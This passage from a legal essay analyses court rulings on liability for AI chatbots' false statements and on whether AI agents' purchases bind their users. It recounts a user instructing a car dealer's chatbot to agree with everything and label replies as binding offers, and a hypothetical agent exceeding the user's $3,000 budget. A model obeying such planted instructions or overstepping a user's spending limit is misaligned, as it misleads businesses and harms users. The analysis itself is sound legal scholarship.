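On the supposed promise, the question was whether anyone had made a declaration of intent, the term in Chinese law for an expression of will that is meant to have legal effect, such as an offer or an acceptance. The chatbot could not make one itself, because the law recognizes only people and organizations as capable of it. Song and Wu (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, a report for China's *People's Court Daily*, give the court's four reasons for holding that the developer had not made one either:

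1. The chatbot has no legal status, so it cannot be the developer's messenger, agent or representative.
2. The developer had not used the chatbot as a tool to set or convey any intention to pay.
3. Neither common understanding nor business custom gave Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
4. The developer had never indicated that it was willing to be bound by what the chatbot generated.

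The first reason is weak on its own, because a letter has no legal status either, yet a company can make an offer by letter. The second and fourth reasons are stronger, but they would not obviously protect a shop that sets up a chatbot to quote its prices.

Liang also claimed that the false information itself had wronged him. The developer would have been liable without fault if the chatbot were a product, but the court classified it as a service, so Liang had to show that the developer was at fault. The court reasoned that a general chatbot has no specific purpose to test its quality against, that its answers are not usually very dangerous, that the developer cannot foresee or control them well enough, and that stricter liability might hold back the industry.

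The court then said that providers must keep out illegal content, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use standard industry measures to make answers more accurate. This developer had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents and bases its answer on them. The court concluded that the developer was not at fault.

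Liang could not show harm either. He said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent time and money checking the facts, but he produced no evidence, and the court found that the invented campus had not materially affected any decision about applying.

### Do the three rulings conflict?

The facts explain most of the difference. Air Canada and Aesthetify deployed chatbots that described their own businesses. An airline knows its refund rules and a clinic knows its doctors' qualifications, so each can check the likely answers before customers see them. The Hangzhou developer would have had to check answers about every university in China and everything else users might ask about. Moffatt also had no reason to doubt the chatbot and paid for two flights. Liang had caught the error before the chatbot offered him money, and did nothing in reliance on the offer except sue. A lack of proven loss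 would not have helped Aesthetify, because the consumer association sought an order to stop, not compensation.

If Moffatt had put the same question to a general-purpose chatbot, Air Canada would have had a good defence, because it neither made nor published the statement. Moffatt could have tried suing the chatbot's provider, but Rivers based the duty of care on the relationship between a company and its customer, and a provider that sells no flights would have had a weaker relationship with him. If Air Canada's own chatbot had offered $100,000 for any mistake, Moffatt would probably not have collected it in Canada either, because few reasonable customers would believe that an airline had agreed to pay that much for a wrong answer about fares.

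A provider of general answers can still be liable, however. In 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. Bastian (2026) reports that the court treated the summaries, which had wrongly linked two publishers to scams, as Google's own content. The legal ground was that false factual claims about a company infringe that company's rights, according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. The ruling is preliminary, according to RIMPA's *German Court Rules Google Can Be Held Liable for AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026). The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, describes a similar ruling from Hamburg against the operator of the chatbot Grok, which had falsely stated that an association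 received government money. In both cases the claimants were the subjects of the false statements and had not relied on them, so it did not matter whether reliance was reasonable.

Some disagreement remains even after allowing for all this. The Hamm court thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a human's because they think machines make fewer mistakes. The Hangzhou court thought that the public does not yet have good reason to rely on what a chatbot generates. People may well trust a clinic's chatbot about the clinic more than a general chatbot's offer of money, but the Hamm court made its claim about machines in general. It supported that claim only by observing that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot that its customers distrusted.

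The rulings also differ on what counts as careless. In Hangzhou, the developer won by showing which precautions it had taken, even though its chatbot's answer was wrong. Rivers had no evidence about Air Canada's precautions and inferred carelessness from little more than the contradiction between the chatbot's answer and the linked page. DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for what their chatbots say on their own websites. That goes further than Rivers did, because Air Canada might have won if it had proved careful testing. But the description fits the Hamm ruling well, since the judges there considered precautions only as a fallback.

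### How far do disclaimers help?

Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Such a notice can help a company by making it less reasonable for users to rely on an answer, and it may also count as one of the precautions a careful provider takes. It helped the Hangzhou developer in both ways. But according to CTILS, the court there required providers to put the notice where users will see it, and to add a specific warning when someone asks a professional question on which their safety or property depends. Providers of medical or psychological services must also meet higher technical standards.

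A general notice probably protects deployers less. Air Canada's link to the correct rule worked a little like a disclaimer, but Rivers gave it no weight. The Hamm court rejected Aesthetify's argument that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes and that patients would look at the doctors' profiles anyway. Google similarly told the Munich court that users could check its summaries themselves, and lost. None of these companies relied on a clear warning next to the answer, so the rulings don't show that such a warning would fail. But it is hard for a business to invite customers to ask a chatbot about refunds and also tell them not to believe the reply.

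A more specific notice would probably protect a company better. If the furniture shop's chatbot told customers that it could not confirm refund terms and linked to the policy, a customer who relied on its "90 days" would have a much weaker case. The shop would be safer still if the chatbot quoted the policy word for word. A notice to users doesn't protect a company from claims by people its chatbot defames, who may never have seen the chat. Consumer law in many countries also limits how far a business can exclude its liability in its terms, so Air Canada might have lost even if it had produced its tariff.

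### The US Federal Trade Commission

DLA Piper found no similar American court decision as of June 2026. But a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or that the claimant was partly at fault.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, takes a similar view of autonomy. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, its chair, Andrew Ferguson, said that AI agents are tools without wills of their own. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct." Ferguson thinks the FTC should enforce existing law before anyone writes new law for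 AI, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*.

Ferguson was talking about AI agents that had broken into other organizations' computers, and he argued that people had told them to do it. His argument fits chatbots less well, because nobody told Aesthetify's chatbot to invent a qualification. The chatbot is more like a hammer whose head flies off, where it matters whether the person swinging it or the manufacturer is at fault. Ferguson's record suggests that he would look first at the business using the tool. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed penalizing Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, for the fake reviews that other people could write with it, and the FTC, under his leadership, later cancelled its order against the company.

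## Can an AI agent make a contract that binds the person it acts for?

In the Air Canada, Aesthetify and Hangzhou cases, the chatbots belonged to companies. Customers now have AI agents too, which compare products, accept sellers' terms and pay. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to book him a holiday for under $3,000 (an example adapted from PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept*, 2026). The agent accepts a $2,900 package that turns out to be non-refundable, and a week later he falls ill and wants his money back. Or suppose it accepts a $3,400 package instead. He didn't see the terms first in either case.

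An AI agent can't be a party to the contract, because the law doesn't recognize it as a person. The seller therefore has a contract with the user or, most likely, with nobody. A court could hold the user to the contract by treating the AI agent as the user's tool, by applying a statute on automated contracts, or by extending the rules about human representatives to AI agents.

### The AI agent as a tool

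Someone who accepts an offer by fax has accepted it himself. Courts take the same view of machines that deal with customers without staff. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held that a driver had made a contract with a car park through its ticket machine, although no attendant was there.

On this view, the user has bought the $2,900 holiday, because he told his software to buy something within a price range and it did. He has probably bought the $3,400 holiday too. The seller received an acceptance and could not have known about his limit, so a reasonable seller would think he had agreed.

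The comparison with a fax machine is weakest here, because a fax machine sends what its owner wrote, whereas the user had ruled out the $3,400 package. There is a better reason to hold him to the purchase: he let the software send acceptances in his name, and the seller couldn't see the instructions he gave it. That reason applies whether or not an AI agent counts as a "tool".

### Statutes on automated contracts

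The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model statute from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted. Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as, roughly, a program that someone uses to start or answer transactions without a person reviewing each step. An AI agent that books holidays fits this definition easily. Under section 14, two of these programs can form a contract even if no human knew the terms, and a program can also form a contract with a human. In their official comment, the drafters called an electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it. But they foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition.

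Section 14 stops the user from arguing that there is no contract because no human read the terms, but he can still challenge the contract on other grounds under ordinary contract law. Similarly, under the federal E-SIGN Act (2000), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act contains no test for attribution.

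UETA's section 10, on errors, would give little help to a user whose own AI agent made the mistake. It lets a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program cancel the transaction if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. He must report it promptly, return what he received and not have benefited from it. This rule suits a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a site with no confirmation page. But here the user's agent made the error and the user typed nothing on the seller's site, so section 10 leaves him with the general law of mistake.

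In 2024 the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. Under the Model Law, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. However, the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

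The user might meet the first requirement at $3,400 if his AI agent had always kept to his budgets. He would fail the second, because an ordinary seller doesn't know his budget. If overspending by AI agents becomes common knowledge, the first requirement will also be hard to meet.

### Actual and apparent authority

The law of agency deals with people who act for others, such as a company's buyers. A legal agent has actual authority if she reasonably believes, from what the person she acts for (her principal) has told her, that he wants her to do what she is doing. She has apparent authority if something the principal said or did leads the other side to reasonably believe she may act for him. For example, a company that makes someone its purchasing manager is usually bound by her contracts even if it had privately forbidden her to spend more than $10,000.

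If a court applied these rules to the AI agent by analogy, the $2,900 booking would probably fall within its actual authority. A human travel agent with the same instruction could reasonably think a non-refundable package acceptable, unless she knew that the user's plans might change. The $3,400 booking is outside its actual authority, so the seller would have to rely on apparent authority. If the user had connected the AI agent to his account with the seller, the seller had good reason to think it could buy for him. If the AI agent placed the order on a site he had never visited, the seller has a weaker case, because legal agents can't create apparent authority by claiming to have it. Agency law might therefore release the user even when the seller did nothing wrong. He would lose that protection if he learned of the booking and went on the holiday anyway, since a principal who knowingly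 accepts an unauthorized deal ratifies it.

A legal agent must normally be a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, includes a comment that a computer program cannot be an agent and is merely an instrument of the people who use it. This is less of an obstacle than it looks, because the law has accepted agents with limited legal capacity. Children can act as legal agents even though they can't fully bind themselves, and slaves in ancient Rome, who had almost no legal rights, could make contracts that others could enforce against their owners, within limits. The more practical difficulty is compensating a seller when an agent wrongly claims authority. A human agent must pay, but an AI agent has no money, so the seller can only pursue the user or perhaps the company that provided the AI agent.

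| Route | $2,900, non-refundable | $3,400, seller unaware of the limit | $3,400, seller knew the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | User bound | Probably bound | Probably not bound |
| UETA | User bound | Probably bound | Probably not bound |
| UNCITRAL model law | User bound | User bound | Not bound if he could not have expected it |
| Agency by analogy | Probably bound | Depends what he led the seller to believe | Not bound |

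Some retailers, such as Target, try to settle this in advance by treating an AI agent's choices as the customer's own, according to PYMNTS. Such a term should bind a customer who personally accepted it when opening an account. If only the AI agent accepted it, relying on the term is circular, because the agent would already need authority to bind the customer for its acceptance to count.

The seller's knowledge makes the most difference at $3,400. The seller might know the limit because the AI agent wrote "My user can spend $3,000" while haggling. A salesperson who read that and then received an acceptance at $3,400 ought to ask whether there had been a mistake. But the seller may also be using software, in which case perhaps no human read the message.

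### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade?

Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a mistake in trading between two programs in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it. On 19 April 2017, because of an oversight by Quoine, its trading program stopped receiving prices from other exchanges and placing orders, which left very few offers on the exchange. Quoine's software then calculated that some customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, no longer had enough security for their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

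That price came from a program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm. The program had placed orders to sell ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate of 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on the exchange's rule that completed trades were final, and Quoine replied that the trades were void for mistake.

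A party can escape a contract if it was mistaken about a term and the other side knew. Neither program knew anything, so four of the five judges asked what B2C2's programmer had known, from when he wrote the program until the trades. He had set the 10-bitcoin price as a fallback for when the program lacked market data. The judges asked whether he had done so knowing that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and intending to take advantage of the mistake. They concluded that he had not. They also thought the borrowers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about any term of the trades. B2C2 therefore won on the contract.

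The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who learned of the circumstances would have thought. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and Mance did not think B2C2 should keep the windfall just because no human was watching.

The majority's reasoning depends on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. In a sense, then, the programmer had decided every trade in advance. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but it matters more that a company may have no idea what price its model will quote, even with most of the randomness switched off. In *Quoine*, a person had chosen the number 10, and lawyers could ask him why. If a travel company has given its model only general instructions and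 the model quotes $3,400, perhaps nobody chose that number.

If courts asked what anyone at the company knew beforehand, the mistaken party would nearly always lose, because nobody there would have known of the mistake. Mance's test seems better for language models, because it lets a court consider what a reasonable seller would have understood from the messages. A court could also treat a message to the seller's AI agent as notice to the seller, like a letter that arrives at its office. The seller would then count as knowing about the $3,000 limit. The majority's question would still be useful if someone had instructed a model to look for other people's mistakes and exploit them.

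### Two offers from car dealers

In December 2023, Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, tried out the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California. He told it to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then said that he wanted a new Chevrolet Tahoe, which costs more than $50,000, and that his budget was $1. The chatbot agreed, but the dealer did not sell him the car.

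Bakke would almost certainly have lost in court. He had dictated the words himself and knew that no dealer would agree to them, so he would have failed the objective test. The low price alone would not have defeated his claim, because common-law courts don't normally ask whether a price is fair.

The case of Zack Giacomelli is harder. He asked BMW Toronto about selling back his 2021 BMW X3, which needed expensive repairs, and the dealer's chatbot, Quinn, offered $27,162.79. That was exactly what he still owed on the car, and the dealer said the chatbot had confused the loan balance with the purchase price, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026). The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made by Its AI Chatbot* reports that when he asked for $28,000, the chatbot replied that this sounded reasonable and proposed a time to complete the deal. An employee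 then phoned to withdraw the offer. Carscoops reports that the dealer valued the car at about $20,000 and that Giacomelli hadn't known he was dealing with AI. The dealer reinstated the original offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it, and Giacomelli accepted.

Mistake would have been a weak defence for the dealer. The offer was about 36% above the dealer's own valuation, but sellers often don't know what a dealer will pay. Giacomelli could have noticed that the figure matched his loan balance, but he might have supposed that the dealer was offering to clear the loan. It also seems easy to attribute the offer to the dealer, since the dealer had set up the chatbot to discuss buying cars. Ontario also has a statute under which a person and an electronic agent can form a contract.

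The dealer had a better argument about acceptance. UCDA, a trade association for Ontario's used-car dealers, argues that there was no contract because Giacomelli made a counter-offer instead of accepting. A counter-offer normally ends the original offer, but UCDA leaves out the chatbot's reply to the counter-offer, which could have created a contract at $28,000. "Sounds reasonable" might be an acceptance, or might only mean that the dealer would keep talking, probably after inspecting the car. The second reading seems more natural for a used car that nobody had examined, but the proposed appointment to complete the deal counts against it.

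### Keeping a record and stopping for approval

In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association and Integra Ledger, a technology company, launched the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard for recording the terms that AI agents accept. A pre-launch draft, Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, requires only that the seller publish a link to its terms. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes a fuller version, in which the buyer's AI agent downloads the terms and computes a fingerprint, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the document. If the fingerprint matches the one the seller quoted, the agent can go ahead. The fingerprint is recorded with the payment, and both sides keep the terms, so either can later prove which terms applied.

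Under the draft Legal Context Protocol, the buyer's own software pauses purchases according to rules the buyer sets. This is why PYMNTS can report that the protocol halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them, while the American Arbitration Association says it doesn't block transactions. The protocol's *Buyer Policy* suggests pausing for purchases above a set price, for a first purchase from a seller, and for unfamiliar jurisdictions or arbitration bodies. A human or a supervising AI agent with more authority then decides. In an example in the protocol's *Appendix A*, a company's AI agent may sign for up to $10,000, so a $25,000 annual commitment goes to an employee.

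A $3,000 cap would have caught the $3,400 holiday. The non-refundable holiday could be missed, because under the draft the software checks items such as price and jurisdiction, not the wording of the terms. A rule requiring the user to approve the first purchase from each seller might have caught it, but it would make the AI agent less useful.

The draft also allows for a digital signature, which Legal Context Protocol's *Level 3* describes as proof of explicit consent. The signature proves that someone used the user's signing key on those terms, but not that he had authorized the purchase. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) identifies the same weakness in Google's payment protocol, which records what each side was shown but doesn't help with a purchase the user never approved. A record of the user's spending limit would help him show that he hadn't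 authorized the $3,400 booking. But buyers normally keep these limits private, so the seller can still say it didn't know about his. The user could protect himself by disclosing his limit, but a seller who knows he will pay $3,000 has little reason to offer him the same holiday for $2,500.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Some sellers don't want AI agents on their sites. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose Assistant can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon's store, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order on 4 August and left its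 ruling in place on 10 September.

The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. The judges wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They therefore had to decide whether the user or Perplexity was accessing Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with the Assistant's help.

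The ruling concerns access to websites, not contract formation. The judges also said they were not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for a civil wrong. Their reasoning doesn't carry over easily to contracts. If an AI agent runs on Perplexity's servers, Perplexity might be the one accessing Amazon, but a holiday the agent books would still be for the user. The ruling could also make things worse for users. In a footnote, the judges said Amazon could still regulate users' access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon might now sue the users instead.

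### Should AI agents have legal status?

If an AI agent were a legal person with money or insurance, a seller could recover from it when it exceeded its authority, as the seller could from a human representative. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (first posted in 2024). They argue that future AI systems with goals of their own should be able to own property, make contracts and sue, mainly because an AI system with no rights has little to lose by fighting humans, while one that can trade has a reason to cooperate. This may be a good argument about such systems, but it concerns contracts they make for themselves, so it doesn't settle who should pay for the $3,400 holiday.

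Deven Desai and Mark Riedl oppose legal personhood for AI agents in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025). They argue that humans should remain responsible for what AI agents do, and that the ordinary ways programs interact already provide means of control. For example, a seller's system can ask for confirmation before it completes a sale. Legal personhood could make things worse for sellers if companies bought through AI agents that had no money of their own. Lawmakers could require each AI agent to carry insurance, but they could just as well require the company that provides the agent to carry it, without making the software a person. A 2024 Utah statute already rules out legal personhood for AI.

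New rules don't require a new legal status. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt argues that the usual ways of managing human representatives, such as incentives and monitoring, may not work well for AI agents, which act very fast and make decisions that are hard to interpret. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents' activities visible and settle who is liable for them. For the $3,400 holiday, it might be enough to have a narrow rule that lets the innocent seller keep the sale and makes the AI agent's provider reimburse the user for anything above a limit he clearly set. The provider can build in a spending cap more cheaply than the seller can investigate every buyer. The user would still bear the loss on the non-refundable holiday, since he never said he might need to cancel.
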